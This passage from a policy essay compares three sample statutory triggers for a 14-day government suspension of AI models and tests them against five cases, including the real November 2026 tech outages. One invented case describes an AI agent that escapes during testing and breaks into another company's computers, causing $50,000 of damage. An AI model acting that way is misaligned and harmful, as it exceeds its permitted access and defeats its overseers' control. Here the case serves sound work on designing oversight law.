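The requirement to compare models is the most useful, but officials can always point to some difference between two models, as they did between Lehman and AIG. A number helps most here, because if officials had to run the same test on every leading model, a company could show that a competitor had scored higher and kept operating.

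A numerical trigger alone doesn't prevent abuse, since legislators can choose a threshold that only one company crosses. Careful wording in one statute also can't stop a president from using another, such as an export control law. The short time limit probably deters abuse more than any adjective in the trigger, because a two-week suspension is a much weaker threat than an indefinite one.

### Three sample clauses and five cases

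The following clauses are illustrations and come from no bill. All three would let the Secretary suspend a model for 14 days.

An open-worded trigger might read, "The Secretary may suspend a model on finding that it creates a substantial risk of serious harm to human life or essential services, that suspending it would reduce the risk, and that ordinary powers would be too slow."

A trigger that uses only numbers could read, "The Secretary must suspend a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it and failures in systems that use it cause at least $100 million in damage within 30 days."

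> *Illustration, mixed.* The Secretary must review a model within 72 hours, and explain the outcome in writing, if failures in systems that use the model cause at least $100 million in damage within 30 days, or if the model scores at least 10 points above its developer's previous best model on a test the Secretary has chosen. With or without a review, the Secretary may suspend any model after making the findings in the open-worded clause.

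Four of the five cases are invented. The November outages are real.

- **Escape.** During a test, an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and does $50,000 of damage. Its developer cannot yet explain why.
- **Sudden jump.** An unreleased model scores 16 points above its predecessor and can break into the software that runs power grids. The company's security is poor.
- **Below the line.** A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations gives effective help with making a dangerous pathogen.
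- **Outages.** Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency.
- **Ordinary fault.** An AI scheduling system misreads dates and costs an airline $100 million. The developer corrects the fault the next day.

| Case | Sensible result | Open words | Number only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Quick review, then suspension if the cause stays unknown | Suspension possible but open to dispute | Missed | No automatic review, but suspension possible |
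| Sudden jump | Suspension until the model is secure | Suspension possible if officials hear of it | Missed | Review, then suspension possible |
| Below the line | Suspension | Suspension possible | Missed | Suspension possible, perhaps without a prompt |
| Outages | No suspension | No suspension | Possible false declaration | Possible review, no suspension |
| Ordinary fault | No suspension | No suspension | False declaration if the model is above 10²⁶ | Review, no suspension |

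The number-only clause does badly partly because these cases are difficult to capture with a number. If most AI emergencies involved one large model doing rapidly growing damage, the clause would have the advantage of preventing officials from hesitating. It misses the escape and the sudden jump because neither has caused $100 million in damage. Lowering the threshold to $50,000 would cover the escape, but also a vast number of trivial software faults.

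A less obvious weakness is that the trigger can apply to outages that AI did not cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the Microsoft failure also interrupted Copilot, the company's AI assistant, so it counts as a failure in a system that uses a model. If the model was above 10²⁶ operations and the losses reached $100 million, the Secretary would have to suspend it, although Microsoft said that AI had not caused the outage. The drafter could change "systems that use it" to "caused by it", but then somebody would have to judge the cause, and the trigger would no longer be purely numerical.

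Officials said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. WJCT News' *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026) likewise found no evidence of coordination or cyberattacks. These statements do not entirely rule out AI, because companies have been hurrying to patch flaws that AI tools discovered, and hurried patching can itself cause failures. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought the outages were probably unconnected, though the weaknesses behind them might be connected.

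A determined official could argue from this that AI had contributed to a serious disruption. The open-worded clause should still block a suspension, because it also requires the official to find that suspending a particular model would reduce the risk. A suspension might well increase the risk by depriving defenders of a tool for finding flaws. Without this requirement, the clause would be much easier to abuse while the public was frightened and nobody yet knew the cause.

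The ordinary fault cost a great deal, but once the developer has corrected it, no substantial risk remains. Under the mixed clause, officials would spend up to three days confirming this. They might start late, because companies can take weeks to add up their losses, but the delay matters little when the fault is already fixed.

Officials using the open-worded clause could suspend the escaped agent's model, but the company would reply that $50,000 is not serious harm. The Secretary would then have to argue that the same behaviour might next affect a hospital. Congress could support that argument by stating that an unexplained loss of control is evidence of a substantial risk. The mixed clause also has a gap, since neither of its numerical thresholds would prompt a review of the escape. Adding one more prompt, "a single unauthorised entry into an outside computer", would close that gap.

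Under the open-worded clause, the Secretary might not learn of a sudden jump, because the clause doesn't require companies to report unreleased models. The test score in the mixed clause deals with this, provided that companies must run the test and report the result. But a developer could avoid a review by improving its models in small steps. On the scores in Kaplan's reply, o1 was 15.5 points above GPT-4o, enough for a review, while o3 was only 6.5 points above o1. It would be better to compare each new model with the developer's best model from a year earlier.

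Officials could suspend the model below the line under either the open-worded or the mixed clause, because neither depends on computing power, but they would first have to find out about it. The mixed clause would not prompt a review if a small developer had never taken the Secretary's test, or if its previous model had scored nearly as high. The Secretary might then depend on a worried employee to report the model.
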